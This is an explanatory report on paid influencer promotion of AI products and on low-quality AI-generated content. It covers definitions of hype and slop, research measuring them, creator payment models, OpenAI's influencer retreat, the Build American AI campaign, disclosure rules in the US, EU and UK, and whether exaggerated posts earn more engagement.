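# Influencer promotion of AI products and the spread of low-quality AI-generated content online

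## What are AI hype and AI slop, and how do creators earn money?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. AI companies pay people with online audiences to recommend their products, and other people use those products to mass-produce low-quality posts, videos and songs. Critics call exaggerated claims about the products AI hype and the low-quality output AI slop. Both depend on creators, who are people or teams that post to an online audience and may earn money from it. An influencer is a creator whose recommendations sway that audience.

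### AI hype

"Hype" can mean either a lot of talk about AI or promotional exaggeration, a distinction drawn in Tech Policy Press by editors of a journal collection on the ethics of AI hype. Exaggeration is the meaning that matters for judging what influencers post, because heavy coverage can be accurate.

Writers disagree about when a claim about AI becomes hype. The essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* defines AI hype as a false promise about what a tool can do now or will do soon. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a lower bar, counting a claim about an AI system as hype if neither sound experiments nor rigorous theory support it. She also asks for precise wording. A developer who reports a model's high score on a multiple-choice exam as "language understanding" is hyping the result, because the score shows only that the model does well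 on the exam.

In this report, AI hype means claims about what an AI product does or will do that go beyond the evidence offered for them. Some of these claims will turn out to be true. The definition doesn't require a claim to be false because someone would have to test the product to show that, and AI products improve so quickly that a false claim in January may be true by the summer. Readers can tell whether a claim is unsupported just by looking at the evidence that came with it.

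In spring 2026, Manus, an AI company that Meta bought in 2025, paid creators to run nearly identical TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounts promoting its tool as an easy side job. Users would find a business without a website, have the AI generate one, and sell it to the owner. One advertisement said the work "takes less than 10 minutes" and could bring in a "potential $5k a month", according to Shopifreaks' *Meta-owned Manus runs get-rich-quick ads promoting AI website tool* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Verge. When The Verge's reporter asked for evidence of the earnings claims, Manus spokesperson Ronghui Li said that the company did not endorse exaggerated claims but did not provide any evidence, according to a copy of the report on TechYes. Somebody may have earned $5,000 a month this way, but the claim is hype because Manus offered nothing to support it.

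Hype can also spread without a sponsor. On 2 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, posted that she had described a problem to Claude Code, a coding tool from Google's competitor Anthropic, and that "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The problem concerned software for coordinating AI agents. In further posts, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), she said that the result was not perfect and that she had been building a toy version on top of existing ideas. The first post was hardly a lie, since Claude Code did produce something in an hour. But *The Influentists* (2026), an essay on the episode, pointed out that the post suggested at first glance that one hour could now replace weeks or months of a team's work. Readers who saw only that post came away with a bigger claim than Dogan had evidence for.

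*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) counts influencers' endorsements and viral posts among the causes of AI hype. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how much of the excitement around any product came from influencers.

### AI slop

AI slop is AI-generated content that is low in quality and effort and usually mass-produced. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), who defend slop as a form of culture in *Why Slop Matters*, add that it typically has a surface polish that would take real skill to achieve without AI. Li and Banks (2026) introduce their study of slop, *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, with a one-minute AI-generated video that had drawn 186.5 million views by then. It follows a poor ginger cat with human fingers whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat in a luxury car.

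According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then kitchen scraps fed to pigs in the 1800s, and eventually anything worthless. (Li and Banks trace it back further, to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime.) In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and formulaic, and people began using it for AI images after generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. In May 2024, Willison's *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) helped spread the AI sense by comparing slop with spam. He argued that much AI-generated content isn't slop, just as much advertising isn't spam, and kept the word for material that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who never asked for it.

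In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a definition of "slop" as very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". *Macquarie’s word of the year is a load of slop* (The New Daily, 2025) reports that Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year in November, by both committee and public vote. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, and the American Dialect Society voted for it on 9 January 2026. By then, speakers could drop the "AI" and still expect others to understand.

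The dictionary definitions differ slightly. Cambridge's could include slop that people made by hand. Macquarie's covers only content that the user did not request, while Merriam-Webster's refers to quantity but not to requests. Researchers using different definitions would get different totals from the same feed.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up who or what made something with whether it is any good. The table separates the two.

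| | Good | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Made wholly or mainly with AI** | AI-generated content that works, such as an accurate explainer or a comic clip that someone planned and revised | AI slop, such as mass-produced cat melodramas |
| **Made by a person** | Ordinary good work, including AI-assisted work such as an article whose author used AI to translate a source | Human-made junk, such as clickbait, with or without AI assistance |

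AI-assisted content sits in the bottom row because a person made it and AI only helped, for instance with research, editing or translation. Some work could arguably fit either row, such as a video whose creator spends a week on the script and then has AI generate every frame. Some creators in Li and Banks's material objected to calling such hybrids "slop". The top right cell also includes some work that isn't strictly slop, since a person can put great care into an AI film and still make a bad one.

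### How researchers define slop

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, began by asking 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop and list its signs. They sorted the answers under three headings:

- Information utility: whether a text says much for its length, and whether what it says is relevant.
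- Information quality: factual errors and bias.
- Style: repetition, stock templates, poor organisation, and an unsuitable or wordy tone.

Irrelevance came up most often, in nine of the answers.

Professional copy-editors then marked up news articles, some of them human-written, and short AI-generated answers to search queries. In the main round, three editors each judged whether a whole text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages.

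The editors barely agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across the three pairs of editors. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is less common, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure designed to handle that problem still gave just 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more on which passages to highlight, with an overlap of 64% to 80% depending on the pair, so people can apparently identify the same bad passages and still disagree about whether the whole text is slop. Editors were also more likely to label a text slop when it had more highlights (a correlation of 0.63).

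The flaws that predicted the slop label also varied with a text's purpose. In news they were padding, irrelevance and a wrong tone, and in answers to search queries they were errors and poor structure. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did badly at reproducing these judgements, even with the editors' own guide. They labelled 3% to 8% of texts as slop and caught at most 12% of those the editors had labelled. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but people disagree about what counts as slop, which limits how closely any software can match their judgements.

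Shaib and colleagues can show which flaws are associated with the judgement "slop". Their sample was not designed to measure how common slop is online, and we can learn little about video from three editors' readings of English text.

Li and Banks instead studied posts by ordinary users. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted them into four themes. A post or comment could fall under more than one theme, so the theme counts add up to more than 516.

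| Theme | Count | What people wrote about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional defects | 305 | Merged bodies, cruelty to animals, senseless plots, falsehoods, lack of a human maker |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Cluttered feeds, controls that seem to do nothing, suspected bots |
| User resistance | 103 | Blaming creators and executives, blocking, boycotts, warnings about harm |
| Entertainment outcomes | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

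From this they define slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". "Contested" means that some viewers enjoy, sometimes guiltily, what others consider rubbish. The 68 mentions of enjoyment are notable because everyone in the sample was using, or replying to, a term of abuse. "Platform logics" are the payment schemes and automated feeds that make slop worth producing. In the provenance category (35 mentions), some posters rejected content simply because AI had made it, even when they liked the message. For them, there is no distinction between the two columns in the top row of the table.

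Li and Banks's choice of material limits what we can learn from their counts. People who write "AI slop" on a forum devoted to AI failures have usually made up their minds already, so the figures don't measure what share of social media users dislike such content. A complaint that YouTube forces slop on people shows how the person complaining experiences YouTube, but it is weak evidence of how the software works. One researcher coded the material and the other reviewed the coding. Li and Banks acknowledge that complaints about merged limbs may well fade as video generators improve.

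### How creators earn money

The simplest source of income is advertising. A platform runs advertisements alongside a creator's videos and gives the creator part of what the advertisers pay. The platform sets the terms and can change them. Fortune (2023) reported that creators on Facebook and Instagram were angry after Meta revised the payouts it had promised them.

Platforms' monetisation programmes pay creators according to views, advertising or another measure of attention, so they overlap with advertising shares. As of August 2026, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to Li and Banks. Platforms also pay bonuses to attract creators from rivals. In January 2025, days after TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States, Meta offered creators up to $5,000 to switch to Facebook or Instagram, Fortune (2025) reported.

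In a sponsorship, a company gives a creator money, goods, travel or another benefit for posting about its product. The fee can depend on how popular the post is. Indicator found that the campaign for Jenni, an AI study app, recruited young creators by promising cash bonuses for viral videos.

An affiliate commission is a cut of the sales made through a link that identifies the creator to the seller, who pays only when somebody buys. Digital Watch's *AI slop’s meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026* lists affiliate marketing, along with advertising and platform schemes, as a way to profit from AI-generated content, since the content is so cheap to produce that even a tiny response can cover the expense.

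Finally, creators sell their own products, mostly courses and subscriptions. On his blog, for instance, Willison offers a monthly AI digest to readers who sponsor him for $10 a month. People who sell lessons in getting rich need to appear rich themselves. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* describes revenue screenshots, which are easy to fake, as the standard proof in posts by supposed AI entrepreneurs.

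Advertising shares and most monetisation programmes pay creators for attention, whatever the viewer does afterwards, which suits someone making cat videos in bulk. Affiliate links and courses pay only if a viewer buys, so creators can earn more by exaggerating how good a tool is or how much income it can bring. Sponsors may pay for attention or for sales.

How much attention a post gets on the big platforms depends largely on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. When someone opens an app, the software uses past behaviour to estimate the chance that this person will watch, like, comment on or share each candidate post. It combines the estimates into a score, typically a weighted sum, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. If a like counts for 1 point and a share for 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores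 0.15, while a post with chances of 6% and 4% scores 0.26 and appears first. The software uses the person's actual reaction in its next estimates, so early engagement tends to bring more viewers, who bring more engagement. Angry comments count as engagement, as do likes from bots if the platform fails to filter them out. The score doesn't reflect accuracy or quality unless the platform adds some measure of them. Li and Banks note that liking and sharing AI-generated posts brings users more of them, and that a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, has said the company treats such content like human-made content.

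Some creators earn money by promoting AI tools, others use the tools to mass-produce content, and some do both, for instance by making AI videos to earn money from views and then selling viewers a course on how to make them. Promotion can also lead people to produce this content. Summarising an investigation by the journalist Jason Koebler, Willison (2024) wrote that the AI images flooding Facebook seemed to come mainly from individuals in countries like India and the Philippines, who were inspired by get-rich-quick influencers on YouTube and were exploiting Facebook's bonus programme. Sellers of ordinary goods also combine influencer promotion with AI-generated content. A lawsuit covered by 404 Media alleges that the supplement brand Rosabella made unfounded medical claims on TikTok through paid influencers and AI-generated characters, including fictitious doctors.

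## How do AI companies pay creators to promote their products?

AI companies pay creators for anything from a single post to a contract lasting months. The type of deal affects the price and how much control the company has over the message.

### The forms of deal

In the simplest deal, a company pays for a single post. The company or its agency sends the creator a brief with points to make and often asks to approve the post before it goes up. According to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026), a summary of a CNBC report, many AI brands pay up to $100,000 per post in short campaigns. Sponsored posts about AI usually show a tool doing a job, such as debugging a program. A demonstration persuades better than a slogan and is some evidence that the tool can do the job, but a company that approves the post can keep failed attempts out of it.

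In a campaign lasting several months, a creator publishes a series of posts or videos, often on more than one platform. The repetition makes the product start to look like part of the creator's routine. The company may also influence what the creator says without asking, because a creator who hopes for a renewal has a reason to keep quiet about any complaints.

On a free trip, the company gives the creator travel, accommodation and something worth filming. The terms can be strict. In Passionfruit's *The Cost of a Free Trip*, a creator describes a deal with a travel business, unrelated to AI, that offered her flights and ten days of five-star accommodation. In return, she agreed to a few stories a day, an interview and two posts that had to stay up for a year, and the company could reuse all the posts in its marketing. "It felt like nothing," she wrote, since she would probably have shared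 that much anyway. Other hosts require no posts and count on their guests to film a pretty place. These hosts still control the guest list, setting and schedule, even though guests decide what to say.

Early access lets a creator use a product before the public can, which gives the creator something new to show and the company publicity around a release. In November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested these terms by giving the public a way to use it. Data Phoenix reports that they considered access unfair compensation from a company valued at $150 billion. In an open letter, they also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that the artists only had to use the model responsibly and keep confidential details private. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could require approval for any video the artists shared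 without requiring them to share any.

Affiliate schemes pay the creator a share of each sale and give the company the least control over what creators say before they post. If a tool costs $20 a month and the company pays a 20% commission for the first year, the creator earns $48 from each subscriber who stays that long. The company can set rules about what affiliates may claim, but checking thousands of posts is hard.

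### What the deals pay

The largest reported fees are $400,000 to $600,000 per creator, which CNBC said in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators for partnerships lasting several months. Shibu attributes the range to "sources", but Plunkett's scathing comment piece, *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, quotes CNBC's wording, which refers to one unnamed "person familiar with the deals". The terms are private, so outsiders can't check the range or tell how many creators earn that much.

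Megan Lieu, a data scientist turned business creator, told CNBC that her biggest contracts, for any client, are normally around $30,000. The reported Microsoft and Google fees are 13 to 20 times as large. Lieu did not disclose what she had earned from AI companies, but said her biggest sponsorship to date was with Anthropic.

AJ Eckstein, chief executive of Creator Match, an agency that arranges such deals, told CNBC that interest from AI companies was rising sharply from month to month. He said some of the bigger companies have so much money that "they don't care to negotiate". Because his agency works in this market, he has a strong incentive to talk it up.

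The same coverage includes an estimate from Sensor Tower, a market-research company, that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on US digital advertising in 2025, up 126% from the year before. That money pays for advertisements, and creators' fees are a separate cost, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much AI companies pay creators. A company may pay for both in one campaign, if it pays a creator for a video and then pays a platform to show it to more people.

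### Why creators accept or refuse

Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, immediately turns down any AI deal. He rejected $20,000 to promote image generators and said he would have rejected more, because he could not support something that would make it "harder for normal people to make a living". Charlee Remitz, another influencer, considers it unethical to accept perks from an AI company. She spent June 2026 campaigning, unpaid, for restrictions on data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on.

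Creators who accept paid promotions often say they already believe in the technology. Lieu described herself as "moving in the direction of change, not against it". Grace McCarrick, who gives advice on interviews and workplace skills, said that if a sweeping change is coming, she wants to be in the room with the people leading it.

We needn't doubt their sincerity to see a problem. If companies hire people who already like AI, every sponsored post can be honest and the posts together can still give a lopsided picture of what users think. (Creators also have unpaid reasons to exaggerate, since bold claims attract attention.)

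### OpenAI's retreat in the Hudson Valley

Lieu and McCarrick both attended OpenAI's first influencer trip, around the start of August 2026. The company took a group of creators to Wildflower Farms, a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley, for two days. It had just launched ChatGPT Work, a set of tools for office tasks, and the guests took classes on it. They also painted, met a beekeeper and ate farm-to-table dinners, and they went home with branded canvas bags and jars of honey.

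OpenAI would not disclose how many creators it had invited to its influencer retreat or how many had refused, according to SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. *美国公众反AI情绪升温 达人为AI公司商单加价20%至30%* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the number invited at about 30. The long dinner table could seat roughly that many people, so the number may be a guess from photographs.

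Most of the guests SAN names already posted about AI, technology or careers. Justyn Berkovits covers AI tools for 171,000 TikTok followers. Lieu has 227,000 followers on Instagram, and McCarrick has 146,000 on TikTok.

Nobody has established whether OpenAI paid the guests a fee. The company did not tell Business Insider whether it had paid them, covered their travel and lodging or required them to post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026). An advertising trade column, Muse by Clios' *OpenAI Sent Creators to a Lux Outdoor Retreat*, calls the guests "seemingly unpaid" but offers no evidence. Meredith Lynch, a creator who criticised the trip, accused them of "cashing their Sam Altman checks", a reference to OpenAI's chief executive, but she also gave no evidence of a fee. Berkovits wrote that "ChatGPT flew me out", which suggests OpenAI paid for at least his travel.

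The cabins where OpenAI hosted influencers cost roughly $2,250 to $5,400 a night, DesignRush reports. Andrew Yeung, who comments on the creator economy, put the trip's cost at $10,000 per person, according to Sataua's *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (2026). For 30 guests, that would be $300,000, less than Microsoft or Google reportedly paid a single creator under the largest contracts.

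The guests posted cheerful videos, many of them more about the resort than about software. Lieu toured her cabin and told followers who wanted similar trips to start posting on LinkedIn. McCarrick ran a bath while describing the experience, and in a recap she praised the people, the activities and the seating as "thoughtful". Nat Lucy filmed a passing deer and wrote that she was letting her AI assistant do the work so she could enjoy more of all this. A video of a deer can make OpenAI look good even though it makes no claim about ChatGPT and so can't be AI hype.

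Many viewers were angry. The top comment on one of Lieu's posts read, "I sold my soul for a 2 night stay cabin, guys." Others accused OpenAI of greenwashing, because it was entertaining influencers in the countryside while building data centres that use large amounts of electricity and water. The company was reportedly close to a $500 billion deal for a data centre in Ohio, and New York had just imposed a one-year moratorium on some AI data centres. Critics also cited OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, Quartz reports.

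The creators Remitz and Lynch also made videos attacking the guests, and Lynch later called the retreat a "propaganda trip" that used beautiful content to sanitise a technology facing resistance, according to The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*. One guest, Marisa Chentakul, deleted her post. Another relabelled the trip as time with "a tech company" before deleting the video about OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image*. McCarrick kept her posts up and wrote on LinkedIn that she "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI". She also pointed out that her critics used smartphones and mostly wore clothes from factories with poor working conditions.

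The criticism drew much more attention than the promotion. According to 虎嗅网, McCarrick's video had fewer than 300 likes in the early days of the dispute and Lucy's had fewer than 15,000 views, while two critical videos together passed 500,000 views.

Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* reports an analysis that seems to show the opposite. CARMA, a media-monitoring company, classed 59% of conversations about the trip as positive, 26.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. Both findings can be true because CARMA measured the tone of conversations rather than the number of views. Half a million views of hostile videos add very little to its negative share if most viewers write nothing. CARMA's figures may also include the guests' own happy posts, which would be weak evidence of how their audiences felt.

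OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the event was "education-led" and let creators try tools they could then demonstrate to their audiences. He called creators an important part of how people learn about OpenAI's products and said the company welcomed "healthy debate".

Rival companies have held similar events that drew less anger. Anthropic reportedly hosted a dinner for creators to promote its Claude models, and Microsoft took influencers to the Super Bowl. Lynch said a dinner with Claude would not provoke the same reaction in her as a luxury resort. So her objection was partly to the extravagance, not only to creators working with an AI company.

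### Build American AI's campaign

OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT Work, whereas Build American AI, a US non-profit, paid influencers to promote a view about national policy. It is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future formed in 2025 to help elect pro-AI candidates in the 2026 midterms and has campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres.

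The journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed the influencer campaign in WIRED in spring 2026, after an agency called SM4 invited her to take part. Several other creators told her they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published long extracts from her article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

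According to those extracts, marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. An SM4 staff member said the client wanted creators to mention "why beating China is so important". Build American AI also supplied sample lines in the voice of a worried parent. In one, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. She fears that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs, and says she is on "Team USA".

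Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said in an Instagram video in early April that AI helps her stay organised and that it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Around the same time, Uche Madson, a motherhood influencer, told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI mattered for innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. They didn't answer WIRED's questions, and we can't infer their Instagram pay from the $5,000 offers for TikTok videos.

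The campaign started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. A briefing document showed that Build American AI wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. When WIRED asked about this supposedly left-leaning content, a Republican operative answered for the group, according to The Tech Oversight Project.

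The Tech Oversight Project's press release calls these "undisclosed influencer ads", which is too strong for Linke's and Madson's posts. Their followers could see that someone had paid for the posts, but not who.

The press release also describes the network as funded by OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. But OpenAI says any involvement was personal and that it neither directs the fund nor has any view into its operations. The fund said the couple had promised $50 million in total. By October 2026, Brockman was reportedly abandoning the rest of that promise after a backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

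Viewers can test a product more easily than a policy. Someone who sees a sponsored video about an AI assistant can try the assistant, and if it fails, she loses some time and perhaps a month's subscription. She can't try out a national AI policy that way, so she has to rely more on the speaker's judgement. It therefore matters more whether the speaker is a mother who has been reading the news or one delivering lines for a fund with a stake in the outcome. Linke's video mixed product and policy, moving from a practical use of AI to a claim about where the country should build it.

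### What creators must disclose

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on deceptive advertising and explains how it applies to influencers in its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. Creators must disclose any "material connection" with the seller, meaning one that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payment counts, as do free products and early access, even if the company doesn't ask for a post in return. By that standard, guests who praised OpenAI after a free stay at Wildflower Farms needed to disclose the stay, whether or not they were also paid.

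The disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand. Lieu told viewers that she was on "a two-day brand trip with none other than OpenAI", which makes the connection fairly clear. Readers have to infer more from Chentakul's caption, "adult summer camp in upstate new york with oai".

The FTC doesn't always require creators who label a post "ad" to name the company that paid them. They don't have to disclose every detail of the deal, but they must tell the audience enough to judge their connection to the company. If a video labeled "ad" praises one company's chatbot, viewers can work out who paid.

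When a post promotes a whole industry, viewers may not be able to tell who sponsored it. In November 2023, the FTC sent warning letters to two trade associations and a dozen health influencers over posts defending the sweetener aspartame or encouraging people to eat sugar. One of its concerns was that some labels did not clearly identify the sponsor. Linke's and Madson's followers also had difficulty telling who the sponsor was.

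The FTC's power to act against Build American AI is less certain. The agency mainly regulates businesses and commercial claims, and US courts give political speech much stronger protection. Federal election law requires many political advertisements to name their funder, but for non-profits the rule mostly covers messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate or ask for donations. A video that praises American AI without naming a candidate can fall outside both sets of rules.

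European Union law is stricter about naming the payer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from paying for promotion that looks like ordinary editorial content. The E-Commerce Directive also requires that people be able to identify both the advertisement and the person or company behind it, so labeling a post "ad" is enough only if the rest of the post makes the advertiser obvious. Since October 2025, the EU has also required political advertisements to name their sponsor. That rule covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so it would probably apply to a campaign like Build American AI's in Europe.

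The United Kingdom also bans hidden paid promotion, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's regulator, tells influencers to put a clear label such as "Ad" where people will see it at once. Its advertising code does not cover advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. These sponsorship labels do not show whether AI made the post, which is the purpose of AI labels.

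### Do creators disclose, and what does it cost them?

Many creators don't follow the rules on disclosing advertising. In a 2024 check by the European Commission and national consumer authorities, 97% of 576 influencers published commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. The UK regulator examined Instagram stories by 122 influencers in 2020 and judged that they had properly labelled only 35% of the advertisements.

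Ershov, He and Seiler reported a much worse figure in *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (2023), estimating that 96% of sponsored Twitter posts about brands carried no disclosure. They used software to identify likely sponsored posts in a collection of more than 100 million. They could not see the contracts, so the estimate depends on how well the software distinguishes paid recommendations from fans' enthusiasm, and it covers only one platform. The three figures don't form a trend because the European one counts influencers who disclose consistently, while the other two count posts.

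Creators may not disclose sponsorships because they expect a label to put people off. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 61 papers. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. These are mostly measures of attitude. A post that people trust less may still get as many likes, so the analysis only indirectly supports the idea that labels reduce engagement.

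None of these studies looked at AI products in particular. The closest evidence comes from the sponsorship market. One agent said he may add 20% to 30% to a creator's normal price when the client is a large, well-funded AI company, 虎嗅网 reports. The same article describes creators who apologised for promoting AI products, or published limits on their own use of AI, after followers attacked them. It also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August 2026 in which 39% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18% expected a positive one. The surcharge is one agent's account, and he has an interest in higher fees, but it suggests that being seen to take an AI company's money can hurt a creator more than an ordinary sponsorship would.

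## Do social-media incentives reward exaggerated claims about AI?

Creators can profit from exaggerating what AI does even when no company is paying them. Evidence on related questions suggests that exaggeration attracts modestly more attention, but nobody appears to have measured this effect for claims about AI on social media.

### How exaggeration pays without a sponsor

Suppose an AI company releases a new model and a creator wants to post about it. More people will stop scrolling for "accountants have six months left" than for "this model is a bit better at spreadsheets". They click, comment and argue, so the recommender system shows the post to more people. Some of those people follow a link to the creator's newsletter, course or affiliate product, and a few pay.

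A creator who predicts that AI will replace accountants loses little if accountants still have jobs six months later, because most viewers have forgotten the post or never noticed who wrote it. The failed prediction reduces the creator's reach only if it makes people react less to later posts.

Creators also have a reason to post about an AI product before testing it. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked mentions of five families of AI models in selected Bluesky communities. For four of the five, mentions rose sharply around the time of a model release or scandal and then fell. A creator who spends two weeks testing a new model may publish after most people have stopped talking about it.

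Here is a hypothetical example, with invented numbers, of what a creator might earn from affiliate links at a commission of $20 per sale.

| | Measured post | Exaggerated post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Clicks on the link (1% of views) | 200 | 600 |
| Sales (2% of clicks) | 4 | 12 |
| Commission | $80 | $240 |

The exaggerated post earns $160 more, so hype pays unless lost trust costs the creator more than $160 per post.

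In this example, lost trust outweighs that gain more easily when a creator exaggerates only occasionally. Someone who publishes 100 measured posts a year earns $8,000, so a single exaggerated post loses money overall if it drives away a little over 2% of the audience for the year. A creator who exaggerates in all 100 posts would earn $24,000 and would have to lose two-thirds of the audience before measured posts paid better.

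The example assumes that both audiences are equally likely to buy. If people who came to argue rarely buy, the exaggerated post's advantage shrinks, and it disappears if that post's viewers are only a third as likely to buy. The result also depends heavily on the threefold gap in views, which I made up and which is the number most worth checking against evidence.

### How common is exaggerated wording?

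The broadest recent measurement comes from Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*. In July 2026 they collected recent posts from influencers, news organisations and other accounts on six platforms, and ended up with 13,060 posts from 330 accounts. They looked for five kinds of wording:

- Significance inflation, which presents something as historic or world-changing beyond what the stated facts support. Examples are "changes everything" and "once in a generation".
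- Loaded language, such as insults, shouting in capitals or "catastrophic".
- Attempts to make readers afraid for their own job, money or future.
- Claims to exclusive or hidden knowledge.
- Urgency labels such as "BREAKING".

Significance inflation is the closest of these to AI hype. The coders counted an intense adjective such as "insane" as loaded language, and also as significance inflation only if the post claimed outsized importance. They counted a record backed by a number as neither, and they ignored quoted material.

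A mostly automated system searched posts for listed phrases, filtered out common false alarms such as "critical vulnerability", and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the remaining candidates. About 86% of posts contained none of the listed phrases, so the system could not flag them. Yu and colleagues then calculated the percentage of each account's posts that contained each of five kinds of wording, and averaged the percentages into a distortion index.

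| Platform | Distortion index | Significance inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, posts together with their top five replies | 7.74 | 4.98% |
| X, creators' posts alone | 2.17 | 1.81% |
| YouTube | 3.30 | 5.17% |
| Bluesky | 1.46 | 0.69% |
| Weibo | 0.97 | 2.19% |
| Newsletters and other feeds | 0.78 | 2.49% |
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.47% |

An account's platform mattered much more than its topic. Partial eta squared, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was 0.49 for platform and 0.09 for topic. The topic effect came from X and disappeared when the researchers excluded that platform. For example, politics accounts averaged 12.6 on X but between 1.1 and 1.5 on Reddit and Bluesky.

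AI accounts were fairly calm. Their average on X was 3.6, the lowest of any topic there. Across the English-language platforms, about 1.7% of their posts exaggerated how significant something was, compared with 4.0% for finance accounts. The rate for AI accounts on Weibo was 7.2%, but that figure comes from five accounts, and the software often counted Chinese words meaning "historic" as exaggeration when they appeared in ordinary news.

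These results are fairly weak evidence against the idea that people who post about AI exaggerate more than everyone else, because the researchers picked the accounts by hand and the analysis included only 31 about AI, four of them on X. A sample with more people selling AI courses might give quite different results.

On X, most of the strong wording came from the audience. The top five replies scored 7.65 on the index, 3.5 times as much as the posts they answered. But five replies contain more words than one post, and when Yu and colleagues trimmed the replies to the length of the post, the ratio fell to 1.5. Loaded language accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap. X also ranks the replies, and its ranking may favour angry ones. The creators' own posts scored about the same as those on YouTube and Bluesky, so someone who finds discussion on X overheated may be reacting largely to the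 replies.

Two people also coded 198 of the posts, and their labels often differed from the software's. Yu and colleagues report agreement as an F1 score, which is 1 when the software catches every case and raises no false alarms. The score was 0.87 for urgency labels, 0.50 for significance inflation, 0.49 for loaded language, 0.09 for exclusive knowledge and 0.03 for fear. The human coders accepted only 41% of the software's flags for significance inflation. Many of the false alarms were factual superlatives such as "the largest model ever released", which are common in AI news. The order of the top platforms stayed the same when the researchers dropped the two least reliable categories, so I trust the ranking more than the percentages.

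The software also checks wording and not evidence, so it might well pass Manus's unsupported earnings claim, which contains no dramatic phrase.

### Do exaggerated posts get more engagement?

On Weibo, the only platform for which Yu and colleagues had engagement counts, posts with any of the five kinds of wording received about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes than other posts by the same account, with no clear difference in comments. The finding is tentative because only 134 posts were flagged, and it isn't specific to AI because those posts were drawn from all topics. If views also rose by 20%, the exaggerated post in the worked example would get 24,000 views and earn $96. The creator would then gain $16 instead of $160, and even a small loss of trust could cancel out that gain.

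No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare engagement with exaggerated and careful claims about AI on social media. Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) note in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* that specific knowledge of how media strategies contribute to AI hype is still missing. They identify six patterns of hype in 53 promotional videos, all released by companies.

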